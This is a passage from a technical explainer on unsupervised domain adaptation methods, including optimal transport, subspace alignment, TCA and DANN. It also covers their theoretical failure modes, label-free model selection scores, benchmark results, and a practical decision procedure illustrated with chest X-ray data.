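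Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the ideal solution is unique and recovers the class distributions and their proportions. The source classes must not overlap, and the best map must send each class as a whole onto a single target class. The correct pairing of classes must have the smallest total distance, and no target class may be a mixture of the others.

The second assumption is strong. With target clusters at 6 and 16, moving each class as a whole costs 36 + 36 = 72 for the correct pairing and 256 + 16 = 272 for the swapped one, so minimizing the cost gives the correct pairing. But if classes can split, class 1 can cover both target clusters at a cost of 20, while class 0 stays in place with a share of zero. The third assumption excludes the 120° rotation, where the swapped pairing has the smaller distance.

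Using a narrower family of maps also limits the possible solutions. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) look for combinations of features whose distribution within each class differs between source and target only by a location-scale map, and estimate the target class proportions at the same time. The remaining features can change in other ways.

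### Leaving some mass behind

Unbalanced transport replaces the strict mass constraints with a penalty. Without smoothing, it minimises

Σ γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + τ [KL(mass sent ‖ source mass) + KL(mass received ‖ target mass)]

A large τ enforces the original masses, and a small one lets the plan depart from them. With the classes again at 0 and 10, a 50/50 source and an 80/20 target, enforcing the original masses makes 30% of the mass cross, for a transport cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Letting the source classes send 80% and 20% instead incurs a penalty of about 0.19τ, which is lower when τ is below about 155. If the classes were only 1 unit apart, τ would have to be below about 1.6. The drawback of a small τ is that the plan can also leave out examples that really did move a long way.

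The strict constraints are even less suitable when the source and target contain different classes. In partial domain adaptation, some source classes are missing from the target, and in open-set domain adaptation, the target contains classes that the source lacks. Strict transport then matches every example of a class found in only one domain with examples of other classes.

Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, combine relaxed constraints with a mask that gives an infinite cost to pairs with different labels. They use the amount of mass each example exchanges to identify classes that occur in only the source or only the target data. A single distance limit would be unreliable, because examples of one shared class can be further apart than a shared class is from an unknown one. They assume instead that an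 unknown class is further away only within the neighbourhood of each shared class. The mask needs target labels, which are missing, so the method uses predicted ones, and wrong predictions can block correct pairings.

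## Finding features that do not shift

A mapping method corrects a feature that has shifted. Another option is to leave the feature out. Under subspace shift, a classifier trained only on the features that do not shift is equally accurate on the source and the target.

Suppose a classifier uses two features, u and v. In the source, class 1 is centred at (1, 1) and class 0 at (−1, −1). The classes are equally common, and within each class u and v are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The best rule predicts class 1 when u + v is above 0, and it is right 92.1% of the time. In the target, a new instrument adds 2 to every value of v. The old rule now gets almost all of class 1 right but only half of class 0, so its accuracy falls to 74.9%. A classifier that uses only u is right 84.1% of the time in both the source and the target.

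Dropping v loses some accuracy, since a mapping method that added 2 to v in the source would restore the full 92.1%. Leaving a feature out makes more sense when the change is too complicated to undo. With hundreds of features, the stable direction may also be a combination that nobody would pick by eye, so several methods search for it.

### Aligning principal components

Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, start from principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most:

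1. Standardise the data, then find the first d principal components of the source and, separately, of the target. These are the columns of two matrices, Xₛ and Xₜ.
2. Calculate M = XₛᵀXₜ. This is the matrix that brings XₛM as close as possible to Xₜ in squared distance.
3. Describe each source example by its coordinates along XₛM and each target example by its coordinates along Xₜ. Train the classifier on the source coordinates.

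The entries of M are the cosines of the angles between source and target components. If d is 1 and the two leading directions are 60° apart, M is 0.5 and every source coordinate shrinks by half. If they are at right angles, M is 0 and all the source examples land on one point. If d equals the number of features, XₛM is exactly Xₜ, and both datasets undergo the same rotation, so no adaptation occurs. The method therefore depends heavily on d, which Fernando and colleagues set using either a bound on the stability of the result or maximum likelihood.

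The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the method chooses the sign that brings each target direction closer to its source direction. If the data have rotated by more than 90°, this can swap the classes, as happened with optimal transport.

### Transfer component analysis

Subspace alignment brings directions together but does not check whether the resulting features have the same distribution. Pan, Tsang and colleagues (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, make that part of the objective. Their method (TCA) looks for the W that minimises

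tr(WᵀKLKW) + μ tr(WᵀW), subject to WᵀKHKW = I

K contains the kernel similarity between every pair of inputs, source and target together, and W combines these similarities into a few new features. The matrix L makes the first term equal to the squared distance between the average source example and the average target example in the new features. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The second term, with strength μ, discourages large coefficients in W. TCA reduces the MMD by changing the features, while kernel mean matching reduces the same kind of distance by reweighting examples.

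The constraint fixes the variance of the new features (H subtracts their averages). Without it, W = 0 would be the best solution, since features that are always zero match perfectly.

TCA thus balances similarity between source and target against variance, and Pan and colleagues give examples of how pursuing only one of these goals fails. Minimising the distance between source and target can select a low-variance noise feature instead of the one that separates the classes. If the feature with the largest variance is also the one that shifts, maximising variance keeps the shift.

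In the example with u and v, a linear version of TCA with one component and a negligible penalty picks u. But variance is only a stand-in for relevance. If there were a third feature that was pure noise, did not shift and had a larger variance than u, TCA would rank it above u. Pan and colleagues address this weakness with a version that uses the source labels. Domain-invariant component analysis, which Kouw and Loog describe, addresses it with a constraint that preserves the relation between inputs and classes.

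### Training against a source-against-target classifier

Neural networks can learn the features and the classifier together. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) presents the best-known method, DANN, which has three parts: a feature extractor, a label classifier and a source-against-target classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor turns a batch of source and target inputs into features.
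2. The label classifier predicts the labels of the source examples, and the source-against-target classifier predicts where every example came from.
3. Each classifier updates its parameters to reduce its own loss.
4. The feature extractor updates its parameters to reduce the label loss and to increase the source-against-target loss.

A gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), makes step 4 easy to program. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the source-against-target loss by a negative number during backpropagation. The size of this number sets the strength of the alignment.

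If DANN's training fully succeeds, even the best classifier for telling source examples from target examples is right only 50% of the time. DANN lowers the source error and the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error. It does not measure λ, the lowest combined source and target error, and changing the features can raise λ.

### Perfect invariance and total failure

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails badly. Each input x is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 from 1½ up. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on the source or the target, so λ is 0.

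Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the features are perfectly invariant. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given feature value, it is wrong in exactly one of the two places, so

Rₛ + Rₜ = 1

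A classifier that labels every source input correctly gets every target input wrong, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. A different extractor, which maps each target input x to 2 − x, would have matched the distributions just as well and let the classifier make no mistakes. But we cannot tell from unlabelled target data which of the two extractors is better.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that dropping a feature can have the same effect. In its example, two features range from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 whenever the second is positive. The features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either feature alone has the same distribution in both domains and predicts every source label. However, a classifier that keeps only the first feature gets every target label wrong, while one that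 keeps only the second gets them all right.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with the average disagreement between the true source and target labels for the same features. In their example, these labels disagree completely after the transformation. Low source error and matching features are enough for low target error only if the disagreement is also small, and checking this requires target labels.

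### Why different class proportions force errors

The classes are equally common in all of these examples. When the proportions differ, matching the features makes some errors unavoidable. Let z be the features, and let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions: the square root of their average KL divergence, in bits, from the midpoint between them. For any classifier that uses z, Zhao and colleagues prove that

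Rₛ + Rₜ ≥ ½ [d(Pₛ(y), Pₜ(y)) − d(Pₛ(z), Pₜ(z))]²

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier calculates its predictions from z, so the source and target predictions cannot be further apart than the source and target features.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true class proportions is at most the sum of three distances: from the true source proportions to the predicted ones, from those to the predicted target proportions, and from those to the true target proportions.
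3. A classifier that is rarely wrong predicts each class about as often as it occurs. The first and last of these distances are therefore at most √Rₛ and √Rₜ.
4. It follows that √Rₛ + √Rₜ is at least the difference in square brackets. Squaring both sides, and using (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), gives the bound.

With perfectly matched features, a 50/50 source and an 80/20 target, the bound on the sum of the source and target errors is 3.7%. This is very loose, since the earlier counting argument about feature matching gives at least 30%. With equal class proportions the bound is zero, even though total failure is still possible, as described above. The bound also holds when the source and target have separate feature extractors.

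Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of three datasets of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, although the experiment did not vary the class proportions separately from the images.

### Lost information and missing classes

As with importance weights based on learned features, P(y|z) can change even when P(y|x) does not, if the features z lose information about the label. Measuring the resulting extra error on the target data requires target labels.

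In the three-input example, A and C together make up 60% of both the source and the target, so a feature that records only whether the input is B is perfectly invariant. Because A and C both usually have label 1, a classifier based on this feature reaches the best possible target accuracy of 81%.

Now suppose that C has label 1 only 10% of the time in both the source and the target. Of the A and C examples combined, 77% have label 1 in the source, where most of them are A, and 23% do in the target, where most are C. A classifier based on the invariant feature is 78% accurate on the source and 46% on the target. The unadapted rule, which predicts 1 only for A, is 86% accurate on both. The lower source accuracy is a sign that the invariant feature is a poor choice here, but a method that puts enough weight on alignment would still use it.

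Johansson and colleagues also argue that adaptation does not require identical distributions. If the target contains only some of the source's classes, a classifier trained on the source was trained on every class in the target. They tested this by using MNIST as both source and target and removing digits from the target one at a time. DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target digits had photographs as backgrounds, DANN helped at first, but with enough digits missing it was no better than ordinary training.

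When Johansson and colleagues kept DANN's features and refitted the classifier with target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had therefore lost little of the information needed to classify the target, and most of the damage in these tests came from matching the wrong classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' theory.

Johansson and colleagues propose a relaxed form of alignment that penalises only target inputs, or features, for which the source density is below a chosen limit and the target density is higher. A digit missing from the target then adds no penalty. In one of their examples, the source fully covers one target and only partly covers another. MMD is larger for the fully covered target, while the new measure is 0 for that target and 0.33 for the other. They also suggest training the network to reconstruct its inputs from the features,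 to lose less information. Their experiments test DANN but not the relaxed penalty, so its practical value is unclear.

### Aligning features with class weights

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep the alignment but correct it for the class proportions. They assume generalised label shift, meaning that P(z|y), the distribution of features given the class, is the same in the source and the target. This is target shift in the features instead of the raw inputs, so photographs and drawings of cats may look different as long as their features have the same distribution.

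If the assumption holds, Rₛ + Rₜ is at most twice the classifier's source error on its worst class, which can be estimated from labelled source data. Constant features also satisfy the assumption, but they leave the worst-class error high.

The method adds two steps to DANN:

1. After each epoch, estimate the class weights from the network's predictions, much as BBSE does.
2. In the next epoch, multiply each source example's part of the source-against-target loss by its class weight. The target features then have to match a source with the target's class proportions.

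The label loss also counts every class equally. Matching the weighted distributions ensures generalised label shift if the features fall into separate regions, one for each class, and each region holds the same class in the source and the target. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the regions swap classes between the source and the target, and all the class weights are 1, so weighting changes nothing and the failure remains.

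The table shows average accuracy on the target. In the rows marked "unbalanced", the researchers kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. VisDA uses synthetic images as the source and real images as the target.

| Data | No adaptation | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
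| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Weighting added less than 2 points on the original digits and VisDA, and 6 to 9 points on the unbalanced versions. Almost all the gain came from weighting the alignment. On the unbalanced digits, using the true weights only in the alignment gave 94.4%, while using them only in the label loss gave 84.5%. This fits the earlier finding that weights in the label loss have little lasting effect on large networks.

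These are the highest test accuracies reached during training, which amounts to using target labels to choose when to stop, so real users would probably get lower accuracy. The gains may not carry over to other shifts either. In RLSbench, a similar weighted version of CDANN barely beat the original.

### Simulating the target from the source

Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, argued that invariance is the wrong goal when one dataset is more informative than the other. For example, blurring an image removes detail that cannot be recovered, so a network that must produce matching features for sharp and blurred images has to discard whatever the blurred ones lack.

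Akdemir instead finds a random transformation that turns source inputs into target inputs without using their labels, and trains on the transformed data. The deficiency δ is the largest distance, over all classes, that remains between the simulated and real P(x|y) under the best such transformation. If the distance is at most ε in every class, the probability of any event within a class differs by at most ε. A classifier's error on the target is then within ε of its error on the simulated data, provided both have the same class proportions.

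Suppose the classes follow N(0,1) and N(2,1) in the source, and N(0,4) and N(2,4) in the target, where the second number is the variance. Adding Gaussian noise with variance 3 to the source data reproduces the target distribution exactly. The best possible accuracy is 84.1% on the source and 69.1% on the target. A classifier using features with the same P(z|y) in both domains could not exceed 69.1% on either one, whereas adding noise to simulate the target still leaves the original classifier available for source data.

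Akdemir tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a blurred and noisy target. CycleGAN, which learns to translate images in both directions, represented invariance.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0% | 17.5% |
| CycleGAN | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Simulation | 81.2% | 26.5% |

Simulation preserved source accuracy, but CycleGAN was 8 points better on the target. Simulation is therefore "safer" mainly for someone who still needs the classifier on the source. The test did not include DANN or any other method that aligns features.

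The guarantee depends on simulating each class correctly, but without labels we can check only whether the simulated inputs match the real ones as a whole. A very flexible simulator could swap the classes and still pass this check, just as a feature extractor can. Akdemir's simulator could only add blur and noise, which made a swap unlikely but limited how well it could imitate other changes.

### Alignment on pretrained features

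A pretrained network may already represent source and target inputs similarly, in which case alignment would help little. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested this on text. They froze several pretrained language models and trained a small network on the models' outputs to tell positive from negative customer reviews. The targets were film reviews and financial news.

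On film reviews, DANN, an MMD penalty or both together never raised the macro F1 score by more than 0.003, and they lowered it by as much as 0.020. The results on financial news depended on the pretrained model:

| Pretrained model | No alignment | DANN | MMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
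| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Alignment helped most when the model knew little about financial language. DANN harmed FinBERT, possibly by suppressing the financial features that made it useful. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also warns that adversarial alignment can distort useful structure in the features.

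The financial test had only 93 sentences, so FinBERT's loss with DANN amounts to roughly ten sentences, and the scores in the table come from single runs. Using a larger model was not enough on its own. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.421 over three runs without alignment, and alignment did not clearly help. The same model reached 0.944 after Tran and colleagues adapted it to film reviews.

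Results on images suggest that pretrained features reduce the need for alignment but not for adaptation in general. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026), an adapted model beat CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, on every task. For object detection, *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports no extra benefit from adding feature alignment to training on labels predicted by a strong pretrained model. Pretrained features can also guide alignment. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) averages them within each source class and uses these fixed averages as reference points for both the source and the target.

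## Choosing a method and its settings without target labels

Every correction has settings. Importance weights need a kernel width or a clipping limit, optimal transport needs a degree of smoothing, and DANN needs a strength of alignment and a point at which to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, an analyst chooses settings, and chooses between methods, by comparing accuracy on held-out labelled data. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target data have no labels, and choosing by accuracy on held-out source data can select a classifier that is less accurate on the target. In the three-input example, the rule that predicts 1 only for A scores 79% on the source and 51% on the target, while the rule that predicts 1 only for C scores 45% and 73%.

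### Scores that need no target labels

Importance-weighted validation calculates accuracy on held-out source examples, weighting each one by Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x). In the three-input example, this gives both rules their true target accuracy, so an analyst would pick the right one. The method requires the same two conditions as weighted training.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) applies the weights to a network's features instead of the raw inputs. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026, first appeared in 2019) add a correction that reduces the variance of the estimate. The correction divides by the variance of the weights. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the score can therefore become enormous or undefined when the weights are nearly equal.

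Circular validation, also called reverse validation, makes a round trip:

1. Adapt a classifier from the source to the target and predict the target labels.
2. Treat the target with its predicted labels as a new source, and adapt back to the original source.
3. Compare the labels predicted for the source with the true ones.

Circular validation requires training twice, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Errors in the two directions can also cancel out. In the earlier example where the data rotate by 120°, optimal transport moves each class onto the other, so every predicted target label is wrong. On the way back, transport swaps the classes again and recovers every source label, so circular validation gives a score of 100% to a classifier with a target accuracy of 0%.

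Other scores use only the classifier's outputs on the target. One is prediction entropy, which measures how unsure the classifier is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.06 for a 99/1 prediction. The analyst picks the classifier with the lowest average entropy, but a classifier that confidently puts every input in one class also has an entropy near zero.

The information maximisation (IM) score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, so it is high when predictions are confident and varied. It is biased towards classifiers that predict all classes equally often. If 90% of the target belongs to one of two classes, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.33, while a fully confident classifier that assigns half the target to each class scores 0.69.

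Soft neighbourhood density (SND) measures whether each target example has many close neighbours, which can indicate well-separated clusters, but it is also high if the network has collapsed all examples into one cluster. *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MixVal, which blends pairs of target examples and checks whether the classifier's predictions for the blends are consistent with its predictions for the originals. Blends within a cluster test how dense it is, and blends across clusters test the boundary between them.

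These target-only scores measure how well structured the predictions are, so wrong predictions can still score well. For example, swapping the names of two classes in every prediction would leave all of the scores unchanged.

### How SKADA-Bench tests the methods

Lalou and colleagues compared adaptation methods using six of these scores. The figures here come from the version of their 2024 benchmark that covers 20 shallow methods, which work on fixed features, and seven deep methods, which learn the features. It has four simulated datasets, one for each type of shift, and eight real ones with 51 source-target pairs. The procedure for the shallow methods, called nested cross-validation, is:

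1. Split the source and target data at random into training data (80%) and test data (20%), and repeat this five times.
2. Split each training set again in the same way. Train the method with different settings and calculate the scores on the held-out part, without using target labels.
3. Retrain with the settings that scored best, and use the labels of the target test data to measure accuracy.

For comparison, Lalou and colleagues also chose settings using target labels. Labels influenced the main results too, because for each method the researchers report the score that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose the score without that information, so their accuracy would probably be somewhat lower.

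### Simulated shifts

The table shows target accuracy on the simulated data, which have two features and two classes. The last row is for a classifier trained on labelled target data.

| Method | Covariate shift | Target shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 88% | 85% | 66% | 19% |
| KLIEP (importance weights) | 88% | 86% | 66% | 19% |
| Linear map between Gaussians | 73% | 73% | 76% | 18% |
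| Exact optimal transport | 72% | 57% | 82% | 2% |
| Transfer component analysis | 52% | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Trained on the target | 92% | 93% | 82% | 98% |

Transport fully corrected the conditional shift but lowered accuracy by 28 points under target shift and by 16 points under covariate shift, consistent with the earlier examples.

Transfer component analysis (TCA) had the highest accuracy under subspace shift, but its 62% was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. In a separate comparison of base classifiers, TCA scored 51% to 56% on the same problem.

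Weighting barely helped with covariate shift because the base classifier was a flexible support vector machine (SVM). Lalou and colleagues repeated the test with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, and with XGBoost:

| | Logistic regression | SVM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| Best weighting method | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Trained on the target | 91% | 92% | 89% |

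This matches the theory that weights matter when a model cannot fit the whole pattern. Switching from logistic regression to an SVM, without adaptation, recovered almost as much accuracy as the best weights did. Accuracy also depended heavily on the weight estimator. With logistic regression, weights from fitted normal distributions gave the 89%, KLIEP left accuracy at 80%, and weights from a source-against-target classifier lowered it to 55%.

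Some methods could correct a shift but needed target labels to find the right settings. MMDTarS, a weighting method designed for target shift, reached 86% with settings chosen without target labels. With settings chosen using those labels, it reached 93%, as good as training on the target. Under subspace shift, transfer subspace learning, which looks for a shared projection of the data, went from 20% to 86% when target labels were used to choose its settings.

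### Real datasets

The table gives average accuracy on the real targets. The number of source-target pairs is in brackets.

| Dataset | No adaptation | KLIEP | Linear map | Exact transport | TCA | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31, photographs (6) | 65% | 65% | 66% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| Office-Home, images (12) | 56% | 56% | 57% | 51% | 2% | 80% |
| MNIST and USPS, digits (2) | 54% | 54% | 64% | 61% | 7% | 96% |
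| Newsgroup posts (6) | 59% | 60% | 82% | 76% | 61% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews (12) | 70% | 69% | 70% | 68% | 61% | 73% |
| Mushrooms, table (2) | 72% | 72% | 76% | 63% | 49% | 100% |
| Phishing websites, table (2) | 91% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 48% | 97% |
| Brain signals (9) | 55% | 55% | 61% | 47% | 26% | 64% |
| Average of the eight | 65% | 65% | 71% | 64% | 32% | 87% |

Most weighting methods stayed close to the unadapted classifier. Lalou and colleagues suspect that the source support does not cover the target in the image datasets. When it does not, the selected settings often make the weights nearly equal. The weights from normal distributions scored only 11% on the digits, although they were the best choice for logistic regression on the simulated data.

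The linear map between Gaussians had the best average rank of the 20 methods, followed by CORAL, another linear map. Both were also among the fastest. But the Gaussian map closed only about a quarter of the gap between no adaptation and training on the target, and half of its total gain came from the newsgroup posts. On Amazon reviews, training on the target itself added only 3 points, so there was little to gain.

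Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear methods as a safe default when the type of shift is unknown. Results on the real datasets support this, but the Gaussian map, one of these methods, lowered accuracy by 15 points on the simulated covariate shift. So these methods may be safe on average but can still do serious harm when the inputs have changed for a real reason and the labels have not.

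### How well the scores predicted accuracy

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy using target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV, prediction entropy, SND | 0.06 or less |

Circular validation was the best score for 10 of the 20 methods, and importance-weighted validation was the best for five. But when either score was close to 100%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

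The correlations combine results from different datasets and methods. On an easy dataset, both accuracy and the circular score tend to be high, which raises the correlation without helping anyone choose settings for a given dataset. The rankings of the scores are better evidence, and circular and importance-weighted validation did best there too.

MixVal's correlation is modest, although Hu and colleagues report that the method selects models better and more consistently than earlier scores. MixVal and most of its competitors were developed for deep networks, while these correlations come from shallow methods.

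### Deep methods

Lalou and colleagues also trained deep networks on four of the datasets. One of the methods, minimum class confusion (MCC), trains a network to make predictions on target data that are less ambiguous between classes.

| Method | Digits | Office31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| DeepJDOT | 90% | 82% | 62% | 54% |
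| MCC | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| Trained on the target | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

MCC improved accuracy on all three image datasets but closed less than half of the gap on Office31 and Office-Home. On the brain signals, which averaged only 288 examples per recording session, no deep method beat the unadapted network. The linear map, applied to features that specialists had designed for such signals, reached 61%, higher than a network trained on the target. The deep results come from a single outer split, so small differences mean little.

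A better starting network can matter as much as the adaptation. *UDA-Bench* (2024) found that adaptation methods help less as the underlying image networks improve.

### What happened to earlier claims of progress

Many published results relied on target labels that a real user would not have. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 30 used all the target labels to select models. In six papers, the stated selection method was reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, but the code for five used target labels and the code for the sixth used prediction entropy.

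Musgrave and colleagues then tested the algorithms from 20 papers on 19 tasks, giving every algorithm the same search over settings. When they used target labels to choose the settings, the algorithms were much closer in accuracy than the literature suggested. Average accuracy on Office31 was 81.3% without adaptation, 86.7% with DANN and 88.7% with the best method. In papers from 2021, the average gap between the best method and DANN reached 20.3 points on one Office-Home task, while the largest such gap on Office-Home in the new experiments was 7.9 points.

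Choosing without target labels lost more performance than the differences between algorithms accounted for. On 11 of the tasks, the researchers first discarded every network whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted network's, then used each score to choose among all algorithms, settings and stopping points.

| Selected by | Average target accuracy | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| IM | 69% | 83% |
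| DEV | 68% | 82% |
| SND | 3% | 82% |

The unadapted networks averaged about 71% on these tasks. That figure comes from held-out target images and the others from target training images, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is not reliable. Even so, adaptation with settings chosen this way brought no clear benefit on average.

SND's 3% is what a network would get by assigning every image to the same class, which is expected if SND favours networks that have collapsed all images into one cluster. DEV did equally badly until the researchers discarded networks with low source accuracy.

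The scores worked better when the algorithm was already fixed. For MCC, selection by DEV gave results only 3.3 points lower on average than selection by target labels. The results of other pairings of algorithm and score varied too much between tasks to be reliable for a new task.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* also concludes that choosing settings with target test labels has made progress look greater than it is. The practice has persisted. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selected its models without labels, but all the published results available for comparison were the best target accuracies, chosen with labels.

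### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, tried to choose the algorithm and its settings together. They used seven source-target pairs, five of brain scans and two of chest X-rays. For each pair, they trained nine algorithms with three strengths of adaptation and saved 50 versions of each network during training, which gave 1,350 candidates. Their selection method works as follows:

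1. For each algorithm, find the candidate that each of several existing scores ranks highest.
2. Average the predictions of all these candidates to get a reference label for every target image.
3. Pick the single candidate that agrees most with the reference labels, counting each class equally.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. DEV-N is a variant of DEV.

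| Selected by | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | All seven pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 92.4% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Agreement | 85.6% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| DEV-N | 83.3% | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| Source validation | 82.5% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

Agreement was 3 points better than DEV-N, the best of the individual scores, and closed almost a third of the remaining gap. Plain source validation came within a point of DEV-N. The comparison doesn't include an unadapted classifier, so it doesn't show whether any of these choices would beat one.

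*Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method, EnsV, which scores each candidate by its agreement with the combined predictions of all the candidates. Combining predictions averages out mistakes that differ between candidates. But if most of the candidates make the same mistake, the combined predictions contain it too, and a candidate that repeats it gets a high score.

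*PAS* (2026) presents a score for choosing, before adaptation, which source dataset or pretrained network to adapt. On four image collections, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation and identified the best source in most cases.

Alignment can also fail outside classification, depending on what differs between the source and target data. Elsemüller et al. (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, studied networks that learn from simulations to infer a system's unknown parameters. Aligning simulated and real data reduced the effect of noise missing from the simulator. But alignment could cause failures when the simulated parameters came from the wrong prior distribution, much as feature alignment does in classification when the class balance changes.

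### A decision procedure

The type of shift should determine the first correction to try, because the scores are too unreliable to pick one from a long list.

| Likely shift | First correction | How to choose its settings | Leave the classifier alone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, overlapping support | clipped importance weights | importance-weighted validation | the model is flexible and fits the source well |
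| Target shift | prior adjustment | calibrate on held-out source data | the estimated class shares have hardly changed |
| A measurement has changed P(x∣y) | a shift or linear map | circular validation | the patients, not the instrument, may have changed |
| Subpopulation shift | a rebalanced last layer | worst-class accuracy | the weakest group is already accurate enough |
| Subspace shift | remove the affected inputs | source accuracy without them | the remaining inputs say too little about the label |
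| P(y∣x) has changed | new labels or missing variables | labelled target examples | no labels are available |

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the people who collected the data what changed, then run the tests for shifts in the inputs and predictions.
2. Label a small random sample of the target, if at all possible. With 200 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, which is enough to detect a serious loss.
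3. Take the matching correction from the table and try only a few settings. Keep the unadapted classifier on the list of candidates.
4. Use the score in the table to pick one adapted classifier. Check that it still predicts every class.
5. Compare it with the unadapted classifier on labelled target examples, and adopt it only if it is clearly better. Otherwise stop, keep the original and collect more labels.

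In step 4, Musgrave and colleagues' filter on source accuracy can help with methods that align features, because it removes collapsed networks. Applying it to weighting or prior adjustment would be a mistake, because both can lower source accuracy by design. In the three-input example, the filter would discard the correct rule.

The comparison in step 5 needs few labels because the two classifiers' accuracy can differ only on examples where they disagree. Suppose there are two classes and the classifiers disagree on 15% of the target. An analyst labels 100 random examples from that 15%, and the adapted classifier is right on 65 of them. Its estimated gain in accuracy is 0.15 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 7 points. If it were right on only 52, the estimated gain would be 0.6 points and the interval would include a loss. When there are many candidates, *Consensus-Driven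 Active Model Selection* (2025) offers a more elaborate method that starts from a label-free estimate of each model's performance and then labels selected examples.

A hundred target labels may add little to a large training set, but they can reveal that an adaptation has failed. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with target labels should use them for training. An analyst can still do that after this check.

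Without target labels, step 5 is impossible, and the justification for adapting has to come from outside the data. For example, correcting the readings is reasonable when two laboratories have tested the same blood samples and one's readings are always 30 points higher. If the only evidence is a high circular score, leaving the classifier alone is safer.

### Applying it to children's chest X-rays

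One of Xiong and colleagues' tasks is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The source dataset, RSNA, contains 26,684 X-rays, 23% of which show pneumonia. The target dataset contains 5,856 X-rays of children, 73% of which show pneumonia. A hospital in this position would know the pneumonia rate in the source data but not in the target data.

In step 1, the hospital's staff would expect P(x|y) to differ, because children's chests look different from adults'. They would also have reason to suspect that the class balance has changed, since pneumonia causes the signs on the X-ray and its frequency varies between groups of patients. They should check that doctors used the same definition of pneumonia in both collections.
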